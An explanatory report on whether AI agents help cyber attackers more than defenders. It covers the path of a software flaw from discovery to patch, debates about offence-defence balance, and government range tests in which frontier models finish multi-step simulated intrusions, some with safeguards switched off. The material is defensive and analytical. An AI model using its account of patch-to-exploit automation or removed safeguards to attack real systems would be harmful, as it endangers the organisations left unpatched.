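# AI agents in cybersecurity and whether frontier models are outpacing defenders

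## How a software flaw is found, fixed and attacked, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little or no human direction. In cybersecurity, agents search program code for mistakes, attack test networks, write fixes and help monitor real systems for intruders. Attackers and defenders can both use them, often for the same task, since both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. During 2026, governments and AI companies warned that these models might help attackers faster than defenders could respond. Whether they do depends on how a flaw passes from the person who finds it, to the person who fixes it, to the thousands of organisations that have to install the fix.

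### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Packhorse is an invented program that unpacks compressed files. It is open source, so anyone may read its code and build it into other products. A hospital's records system, a bank's website and several thousand other products contain it, and some of their owners don't know they depend on it. Its maintainers, the people who look after the code, are two volunteers who work on it in the evenings. Years ago one of them made a mistake, and a file built in a particular way can now make Packhorse run a stranger's commands. This is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. A working way to use a vulnerability is called an exploit, as is the act of using it.

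When a researcher finds a flaw, the custom is to tell the software's maker privately before telling the public, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The private period, called an embargo, is meant to keep attackers from learning about the flaw until users can install a fix. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the life of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long acted as a go-between for people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them.

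On day 0 the researcher writes to the two volunteers. If they do not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, try to reach the maker, and plan to publish 45 days after the first attempt at contact unless they negotiate another date. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

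The volunteers need ten days to confirm the report. Confirmation is slow because many reports leave out details needed to reproduce the problem, others describe problems the maker already knows about, and the volunteers have other reports waiting. CERT/CC notes that each company that receives the report may have to confirm it separately.

The next stage is repair, in which the software's maker writes and releases a fix. The volunteers spend two weeks on the code and another two on testing, because a change that closes the hole can also break products that relied on the old behaviour. How hard this is depends a good deal on who is doing it. A project with two maintainers may have little or no testing equipment, according to *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. A project with commercial backing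 may have trained security engineers, but it may also ask for a long embargo and tell more people about the flaw while it is still secret.

On day 45, after a week of preparing the release, the volunteers publish a patch (the corrected code), an advisory that describes the problem, and a CVE record, a public entry with a standard number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The organisations that run the software must then install the fix, a step called deployment. The hospital must first wait for its records supplier to build the new Packhorse into the product. It then has to test the result on a copy of the system and find a night when the wards can manage without records, and it finishes on day 75. The bank, which has a larger staff and a simpler system, finishes on day 47.

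Once a patch is released, attackers can also study it, identify what it corrects and attack anyone who has not installed it, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains in its advice to local organisations. If the first attack through Packhorse comes on day 48, the time to exploit, counted from the release of the patch, is three days. Some sources count from public disclosure instead, which in this example falls on the same day but need not. By day 48 the bank has been protected for a day, but the hospital remains exposed to a known attack for 27 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA would then have reason to add Packhorse to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

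A criminal could have found the same mistake. As the CERT/CC guide says of embargoes, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." If a criminal had used the mistake on day 20, the time to exploit would have been minus 25 days, and Packhorse would have had a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known. AI companies often use the word more loosely. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a zero-day is any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it, so a claim that a model found thousands of zero-days does not mean that thousands of attacks took place.

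### Agents, chatbots and scanners

Programmers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models. Some scanners compare the software on a machine, or patterns in its code, with a list of known mistakes, and miss whatever is not on the list. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. They find many flaws, but their method is closer to brute force than to reading the code. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many other products use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Running a line may not reveal a fault that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions. A model that can read the surrounding code can work out which combination would matter and try it. The example comes from the company that makes the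 model, and one case doesn't show how many flaws a fuzzer would catch and the model would miss.

A chatbot can do some of this reading. It may point to the suspicious line in a page of Packhorse's code, but a person has to supply the page, run the test and bring back the result. An agent does those things itself. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, describes agentic models as able to perceive, reason, plan and act independently to achieve specific goals. Most of the engineering difference lies outside the model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a hybrid of an AI model and ordinary software. Practitioners call this software a harness, and it connects the model to tools, files and a memory of earlier work. A good harness can make up for a weaker model. Aspen Digital, the technology arm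 of the Aspen Institute, reports in its review of the months after April 2026 that the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness to replicate findings of Mythos Preview with models that anyone could already buy.

### Which delays an agent shortens

An agent would most clearly shorten the search for the flaw in Packhorse. It can read the whole program in one session, guess where the mistake is, write a test, and guess again when the test fails. Its owner can also run as many copies as they will pay for, so an attacker using agents can try all of a thousand possible victims instead of choosing among them, as a human intruder must.

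Turning a patch into an exploit takes the same sort of work. In November 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reported that an AI system had done this with no human involved. If the time to exploit in the example fell from three days to three hours, the hospital's exposure would grow from 27 days to almost 30, a relatively small increase. The bank, which used to finish patching a day before the first attack, would be exposed for nearly two days. Organisations that patch promptly lose the most from faster exploits, because slow ones were already exposed.

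AI agents also weaken embargoes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about and used agents to find it before the public patch came out. A hint such as "something is wrong with the way Packhorse unpacks files" used to be fairly harmless, because acting on it took an expert and a lot of patience. One programmer's experience doesn't show how often such searches succeed. But if it is typical, long embargoes with many participants, which large, well-staffed projects tend to ask for, become much riskier.

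Defenders can use agents to shorten delays too, but speeding up one step can never save more time than that step took. If an agent wrote the Packhorse fix in an hour instead of two weeks, the patch would come out on day 31, and the hospital would be safe on day 61 rather than day 75. Writing the code took 14 of the 75 days, so doing it faster could save less than a fifth of the total. These figures are invented and would differ for another program.

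The remaining time is mostly spent waiting for people. A maintainer has to decide that a report is real and that a patch is fit to release under the project's name. A supplier has to test its product. Somebody at the hospital has to approve the downtime, weighing the effect on patients against a risk that may never materialise. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that defenders had begun to use AI to detect threats but had made little use of it to sort and fix flaws. A year later Aspen Digital judged that validation, maintainers' capacity and organisations' ability to absorb patches had replaced discovery as the constraint.

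Some of this could change. An agent can attach a working demonstration to its report, which makes confirmation quicker, and it can run tests overnight. Phones and web browsers already install most updates without asking permission. Defenders can also use agents for work that does not depend on patches. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating responses. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models.) Much of that work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A SOC that spots the intruder on day 48 can limit the damage at the hospital even though the patch is four weeks away.

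### From August 2025 to December 2026

The early measure of hacking skill was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a contestant breaks into a small test system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in early 2024 the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks in AISI's tests. Models then improved very quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The two scores are not fully comparable because the later model was built for long coding tasks. These exercises also test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. Still, the trend led OpenAI to plan as though each new model might reach the level it calls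 "High", at which a model can produce working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give real help with a complex, stealthy intrusion.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, judges Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to be a notable jump. A larger one followed on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company declined to put the model on general sale, saying it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It wanted better safeguards first, meaning the training and filters that make a public model refuse or block harmful requests. In the meantime, it gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. From 6 October, security professionals could also apply for one of three tiers of vetted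 access to Anthropic's strongest models.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for its forthcoming model Astra. A model meets that threshold if it can produce working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating by late November. On 1 December AISI announced that the model had solved its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks and defences) in all 12 runs. Unlike the weakly defended network that Mythos Preview had beaten in April, the range had no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the test with the model's safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra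 solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the result measures what the model can do, and members of the public should get less help from it with the same task. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nonetheless warned of a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability on the same day as AISI's announcement.

### Three meanings of "outpacing"

People who say AI is outpacing defenders may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

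They may mean that people and agents find flaws faster than makers can repair them. If an agent sends the Packhorse volunteers forty valid reports in a month and they can fix five, that is true of Packhorse. No one is necessarily worse off while only the honest finder knows about the other thirty-five flaws, and the danger depends on how soon someone else finds them. The number of unfixed flaws may not keep growing, either. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes the coming surge of fixes to decades of technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of sound products. That backlog can shrink if programmers and their AI assistants add new mistakes more slowly than old ones are fixed.

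Or they may mean that attackers use flaws before organisations have installed the fixes. The hospital could be a month behind even if the software maker had no backlog, and it would have been 27 days too late even if no AI agent had been involved. To attribute this gap to AI, one has to show that it widened after capable agents arrived, and that agents were the reason.

The remaining claim is that attackers adopt new models faster than defenders do. Safeguards and vetted access are meant to give defenders a head start, but open-weight models limit it, because anyone can download and run them and their maker cannot withdraw access. When the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, AISI put it only four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Aspen Digital. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, had similarly argued that capabilities like Mythos's were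 likely to spread, and that it was a mistake to treat Mythos as a single model to be contained. A lead of half a year is ample time to install a patch but much too short to replace a hospital's records system, and it doesn't help defenders who spend it waiting for a budget.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A browser maker with a large security team and automatic updates might keep up with both repair and deployment while criminals adopt every new model within a week. Packhorse might receive more reports from well-meaning researchers than it can handle while attackers ignore it. The remedies also differ. Paying the two volunteers to work full time would get the patch out sooner, but the hospital would still need to find a quiet night to install it.

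## Theoretical arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Scholars were debating whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace long before AI agents existed. They call this the offence-defence balance, a political science term for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. On land, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs about three times the defender's strength. In cyberspace, most writers think attacking is easier than defending, though they have never all agreed.

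Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (winter 2016–17) argues that whether cyber operations favour attackers or defenders is too broad a question to answer. It instead compares the benefit minus the cost of attack and of defence for one kind of operation at a time. The test case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. The main expense was learning how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges. People rarely store that kind of knowledge on a computer, where an AI agent could read it, so AI may make stealing files much cheaper while making sabotage of a particular factory only a little easier. Slayton also found that skilled labour, not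 technology, made up most of the cost on both sides. Agents replace some of that labour, so their effect on the balance depends a good deal on whether they replace attackers' or defenders' labour sooner.

### The case for attackers

People who expect AI to favour attackers usually rely on four premises: one flaw is enough to get in, failed attempts lose the attacker little, attempts can run in parallel, and defenders have to test a change before they make it.

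*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) illustrates how an attacker could succeed with a weaker AI agent than the defender's. In its example, the defender's agent finds and closes a million weaknesses, while the attacker's finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if even one of the thousand is not among the million. This argument holds only if the two agents search more or less at random. If the defender's agent finds everything the attacker's does, none of the thousand weaknesses gives the attacker a way in.

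One flaw also rarely completes an intrusion. The attacker may have to get through a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send data out without setting off an alarm. If there are five such barriers and an intruder gets past each of them half the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. That is the point of having layers. But an agent that gets past each barrier four times in five will succeed 33% of the time, so a moderate gain in skill at each step makes a tenfold difference at the end. (The same multiplication works for a defender who improves every barrier.)

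The premise that failure is cheap is mostly about money. If a criminal could extort £2,000 from a dental practice and one attempt in a hundred worked, each attempt would be worth £20 on average. No skilled intruder would spend a day on that, but an agent that costs £5 a run would make a profit. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make it profitable to attack the many small and obscure systems that attackers used to ignore. On this view, an agent that is cheap enough to run doesn't need to be an expert hacker. Lohn points out that a failed attack can also hurt the attacker by revealing their methods, servers and intentions. That risk should matter more to a spy with a rare zero-day than to a criminal with a common exploit.

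Running attempts in parallel helps criminals who will rob anyone much more than an intelligence service that wants to breach one particular ministry. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, give a 63% chance of at least one success. Attempts on a hundred different companies come closer to being independent than a hundred copies of one agent attacking the same well-configured server, which will tend to fail for the same reason. Whether or not the attempts are independent, if their number rises tenfold, defenders as a group have to cut the success rate of each attempt to a tenth to keep the number of break-ins the same.

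Defenders need to test more carefully than attackers, and better AI seems less likely to change this than the argument's other premises. An attacker can use an exploit that works one time in three, while a defender who installs a bad update may do as much harm as an intruder. Lohn cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. Defenders also need approval to buy a tool, hire someone or wipe an infected machine, and where approval is the slow step, faster technology mostly helps attackers. Organisations can delegate some of these decisions in advance, at some risk. Lohn thinks that reliable autonomous agents could help where understaffing causes delays, but that judging what an update might break across a large network could require expert-level AI.

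Guo and colleagues weighed asymmetries and economics of this kind and concluded that AI would probably favour attackers in the short term, but that a coordinated effort by defenders could eventually shift the balance back towards them.

### The case for defenders

Defenders' advantages come from owning the software and the network. A company can search its code for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of a Google AI system that found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, after human reviewers had missed it. The flaw was fixed before release. Defenders can also use as much computing power as they can afford. Lohn notes that they can easily scan a gigabyte of their own software, whereas an intruder who tried to scan or copy that much from inside the network would risk discovery.

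An attacker can download the code of an open-source program like Packhorse and search it on their own machine with no risk of discovery. Closed code gives less protection than it used to, because language models can help turn a finished program back into something readable, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Defenders' remaining advantage is the time between the writing of the code and its release. That head start could be decisive for new code, but it doesn't help with code that organisations installed ten years ago.

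Defenders can also shape the environment in which an attack takes place by choosing which machines connect to each other, which programs run, and what still works when the computers fail. Lohn suggests deliberately slowing dangerous actions, for instance by requiring a person to approve mass encryption or a large file transfer. Unlike a patch, such measures can limit the damage from a flaw that no defender knows about. A hospital with good backups and a paper procedure is better prepared for the Packhorse attack, whoever found the flaw.

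Many defenders do not know their own networks well, though. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and secured it. Agents could narrow that gap by reading the logs that human staff have no time for. But giving a defending agent control of the network brings a new risk, because an attacker might trick it into missing an intrusion or shutting down something important.

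Defenders' last advantage is that one fix can protect everyone who uses the software. When the two volunteers who maintain Packhorse fix a flaw, thousands of products that use its code can adopt the fix, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Defenders also share warnings freely, whereas attackers who share a technique on a forum may reveal it to defenders who read it. However, an unknown flaw in shared code can expose all the products that use it, and hardware flaws can be hard to patch.

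In April 2025, Lohn collected nine arguments for each side, considered how progress in AI would affect them, and found no overall advantage for either side. Many of the expected benefits, for both attackers and defenders, depended on agents that could work reliably without supervision. Test results from late 2026 suggest that such agents are no longer a distant prospect, at least for attack.

### What happens when both sides improve

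Lists like these do not show what happens when attackers and defenders get better at the same thing together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a small mathematical model of that case. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker profits only from the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days, S, is

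S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found everything. With 100 flaws, and each side able to find 10, the attacker expects to hold 9 zero-days. If both can find 50, the figure rises to 25. If both can find 90, it falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Equal improvement helps the attacker at first, because two random searches of a large space rarely overlap. Later it helps the defender, because there is less and less left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one does not.

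The formula also shows that, although one flaw is always enough for an attacker, finding one that the defender lacks gets much harder as the defender finds more. When the defender has found 10 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs on average about 1.1 discoveries to get one that the defender lacks. That rises to 10 when the defender has found 90, and to all 100 when the defender has found 99.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, for simplicity, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. They report that the basic mechanism still holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. The defender gains if the two sides find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, and they suggest that highly optimised tools might produce more of this overlap than people working by hand. Two sides running similar models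 on the same code could well overlap in this way. They reach no conclusion about the short-term effect of automation.

Two other features of the model matter more here. First, the pattern appears when both sides' efforts grow together. If the attacker goes from 10 discoveries to 50 while the defender stays at 10, the attacker holds 45 zero-days, rather than the 25 it would hold if the defender also reached 50. Second, the model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, the flaw has to wait for a fix, and the fix then has to wait to be deployed.

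### Few flaws or many

Whether defenders can ever reach the favourable end of the curve depends on how many flaws there are. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) considers this question because the US government had to decide whether to disclose the flaws it found or keep them for its own use. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Schneier wrote that if flaws are sparse, every repair improves security, because China may already have found the same flaw. If they are plentiful, Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different flaws, so a repair will rarely take one away from an attacker. Schneier thought flaws seemed plentiful.

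Ten years earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla had tried to settle the matter with data. If a program contains a fixed stock of flaws and people keep looking, discoveries should slow down as the stock runs out. Rescorla checked a public vulnerability database for this slowdown in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no significant decline in any of them. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, discoveries clearly declined only for the 1999 group. Rescorla claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than finding that the stock never shrinks. Two of the four systems had only 39 and 51 recorded flaws, too few to reveal a gradual trend.

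Rescorla also worked out when a well-meaning finder should report a flaw at all. Publishing a fix endangers people who have not updated, as it did the hospital in the Packhorse example. Staying silent does harm only if a criminal finds the same flaw independently. Let p be the chance of that, let C-private be the damage criminals do while only they know, and let C-public be the damage after publication. Reporting then reduces the expected harm only if

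p × (C-private + C-public) > C-public

If public exploitation would cost 100 and private exploitation 25, the probability that somebody else will find the flaw must exceed 80% to justify reporting it. AI agents raise that probability, which favours reporting, but they also turn published patches into exploits faster, which raises the cost of public exploitation. If that cost doubled to 200 and nothing else changed, the probability would have to exceed 89%. Automatic updates lower the cost by leaving fewer people exposed after publication.

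In a mailing-list exchange in June 2004, a critic told Rescorla that, in practice, different people repeatedly found the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. A later paper from Harvard's Belfer Center examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. Even if p is 20%, Rescorla's inequality favours reporting only if private exploitation does more than four times as much damage as public exploitation. But the Belfer estimate covers a single year and comes from human researchers and older tools. The estimate is probably too low when thousands of strangers can give the same model the same code, which strengthens the case for fixing the flaws one finds.

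*Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter's 2006 reply to Rescorla, provides the best evidence that a program's stock of flaws does run down. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and used the project's code history to find when each flaw was introduced, which Rescorla's database did not reliably record. For flaws already present in the version of May 1998, reports fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of these flaws had been found by the end. Progress was slow, however. Half of the flaws eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years, and 61% of the code in the final version had not changed since the start.

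Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, so some of the fall might reflect waning interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, but the newer code was not necessarily safer than the old.

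Estimates of how many vulnerabilities software contains vary widely. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) offered a rule of thumb of one serious security bug for every 3,000 lines of ordinary commercial code. Ozment and Schechter counted one reported flaw for roughly every 150,000 lines of OpenBSD, a fiftieth as many. OpenBSD's developers may be unusually careful, the rule of thumb may be wrong, or most of OpenBSD's flaws may still have been undiscovered. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

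Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile most of these arguments. Flaws may be sparse in any one well-studied program, such as the Chrome browser, in which case fixing them makes it safer. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and programmers add to it quickly. If that is right, agents could bring a browser close to the end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve while most other software stays near the beginning, where better tools on both sides help the attacker.

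### How a backlog grows

Finding a flaw helps defenders only after somebody repairs it. If a project receives 40 valid reports a month and repairs 30 flaws, its backlog grows by 120 in a year. If AI agents double the reports to 80 and repairs stay at 30, the backlog grows by 600. If repairs also double, it grows by 240.

| Reports a month | Repairs a month | Waiting after a year | Months needed to clear them |
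|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 120 | 4 |
| 80 | 30 | 600 | 20 |
| 80 | 60 | 240 | 4 |

In the last row, the backlog doubled even though the repair rate also doubled, but a new report waits no longer than before. At 60 repairs a month, the project could clear 240 reports in four months, the same time it needed for 120 at the old rate. The number of unrepaired flaws is therefore a poor measure of whether a project is falling behind unless one also knows how fast it repairs them.

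All three rows are calculated as if reports continue indefinitely. If the program instead contains only 500 flaws and nobody adds any, finders reporting 80 a month run out after about six months, with some 310 flaws still unrepaired. At 30 repairs a month, the last repair comes after about 17 months. At the old rate of 40 reports a month, finding would have taken over a year and the backlog would have peaked at 125, but the last repair would still have come after 17 months. Faster finding alone does not finish the repairs any sooner, but it increases the number of flaws that are known and unrepaired along the way. That is a benefit if the project uses the knowledge to fix the worst flaws first, and a danger if the reports leak or attackers' agents are finding the same flaws.

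The outcome is sensitive to how many new flaws programmers add. If they add ten a month, the clean-up takes 25 months, but if they add thirty, it never ends, because the project creates flaws as fast as it repairs them. Murphy and Stone point out that fixes can introduce flaws, so some of the thirty could come from the repair work. The findings on OpenBSD and Firefox suggest that the number of old flaws falls over time, but they are not evidence that the rate of new ones will fall by itself.

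The assumption of a fixed repair rate is also open to question. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of fixes at two open-source projects, Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. If repair depends on people to that extent, a rush of reports will pile up at a project with two volunteers, while a company can reassign staff to handle them. An agent that writes fixes may make repair less dependent on the number of people, though maintainers still have to approve its work.

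### Organisations that cannot absorb the defences

Even a project with no backlog protects only the organisations that install its fixes. Murphy and Stone think that much of the theory overlooks this, because it assumes that defenders notice a growing threat and spend more to meet it. That describes Google, but not what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few or no security staff and struggle with basic precautions. In a 2025 British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, about 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

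According to Murphy and Stone, these firms may have been making a fairly sensible bet. Skilled attackers were scarce relative to vulnerable companies, so a small firm could expect to be left alone, and after a breach, customers whose data leaked bore part of the cost. Cheap attacking agents make the bet worse, because the firm is no safer than before and is now worth attacking. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a firm that never installs updates has a D close to zero, however many flaws Google finds on everyone's behalf. AI therefore helps only the firm's attackers, and its risk rises in step with their abilities. Murphy and Stone expect such a firm to invest only after it has suffered serious damage.

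The survey shows that these firms take weak precautions, but it does not show that attackers had been passing them over for lack of labour. Murphy and Stone infer this from how far vulnerable companies outnumber trained attackers. The inference is plausible but would be hard to prove.

Lohn gives a reason for more optimism. If expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could configure its systems as well as the best-defended companies do now, and small ones might even become harder targets than large ones because they have less to attack. This probably depends more on how the AI is delivered than on how good it is. A firm with no security staff would struggle to act on an agent's list of forty urgent problems, but a hosted email service could use the same agent to protect its customers without any work on their part. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection reaches firms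 this way, through Apple's devices and Google's servers, but many firms also run home-grown software and custom systems that no large supplier looks after.

### Whether defenders should build attacking agents

Zhuo and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the economics of cheap attacks. They argue that safeguards and filtered training data may slow misuse but cannot stop someone running an open-weight model with its restrictions removed. They also argue that ordinary defensive tools can list possible flaws but are poor at predicting how attackers will use them. In their view, defenders should therefore train agents to attack, and test them on copies of their own systems before criminals use such agents against the real ones. They propose broader tests that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained specifically to find flaws in real software, and rules that confine the attacking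 agents to audited cyber ranges. What those agents learn would then be passed to separate agents that can only defend.

Security firms have long employed people to break into their clients' systems with permission, a practice called penetration testing. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents are different because nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, how far the effects will spread, or who will end up using it. Older tools had only one of these problems at a time. A fuzzer may find anything, but it only produces a list of crashes. Metasploit, a popular hacking toolkit, gave many more people access to exploits, but it offered a fixed set and the user chose the target. Agents combine all three uncertainties, so limits on one no longer make up for the others. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain most in the short term, although the technology may later give more people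 access to good defence.

Happe and colleagues are closer to Zhuo and colleagues than they look. They would have researchers test an agent that could sabotage critical infrastructure only in isolation, and not publish it openly, which resembles the confinement that Zhuo and colleagues propose. It is harder to say whether an agent that can only defend is possible. Slayton regards the skills of attack and defence as very similar, which is a good reason to practise attacking but suggests that the two will be hard to separate. An agent that can find a flaw and prove that it is real can already do much of what an attacker wants. Separation looks more feasible inside a network because, as Lohn observes, keeping a hidden foothold on a machine is not much like detecting and removing one.

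Running an attacking agent on one's own code adds to the backlog of reported flaws without increasing the number of repairs. The agent would be more useful for sorting the reports. If it showed that attackers could realistically exploit 50 of the 500 flaws in the example, the project could repair those first, in under two months, instead of leaving them scattered through a 17-month queue. It could safely postpone the other 450 only until a stronger agent became available.

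## Controlled tests of how well AI agents attack

The theoretical arguments depend heavily on whether an agent can carry out a long attack without supervision. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a purpose-built target and recording how far it gets. Most of the public results come from two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. Both use isolated exercises and simulated networks.

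### Exercises and ranges

Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text (the flag), test one skill at a time. AISI grades its exercises by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 exercises: 18 for people with some technical background, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in security, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Runs are short and a program can check the flag, so researchers can give the same exercises to every new model and compare results over time. AISI reports that models were solving apprentice-level exercises in 2023 and began to solve expert-level ones in 2025.

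A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine such skills. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with no login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and counts how many the agent completes. To finish, the agent has to follow a plan for hours, remember what it has learned and recover when something fails.

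Small gains at each step multiply, as they do with layers of defence. An agent that completed each of the 32 steps 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish the range in 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish the range in 72% of them.

The 32 steps take different amounts of work. In AISI's first results, reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%). By April 2026 AISI had raised its estimate for the full range to 20 hours, although the range still had 32 steps. Both totals are estimates, so any claim that an agent did "20 hours of expert work" could be off by a third or more.

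### From two steps to a complete attack

AISI first ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones. Each run had a fixed limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Claude Opus 4.6.

Raising the token budget to 100 million improved scores by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. This requires more money but no extra skill from the person running the agent. The gains were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds roughly the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. On that trend, gaining another six steps would take a billion tokens.

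Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had done so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 soon finished the range in 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. By July the best models were finishing 6 or 7 of 10 runs, according to CAISI (2026).

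Ten runs are too few to rank models closely. A model with a 30% success rate will finish two or fewer of ten runs 38% of the time, so these tests give no reason to think that the first version of Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's later rise from three completions to six is more likely to be a real improvement, because a model with a 30% success rate would finish six or more only about 5% of the time. Anthropic had not released a new model in between. A company can change a model's abilities through further training without changing its name, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

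Results on the isolated exercises were similar. No model had solved an expert exercise before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. When AISI compared it with GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%.

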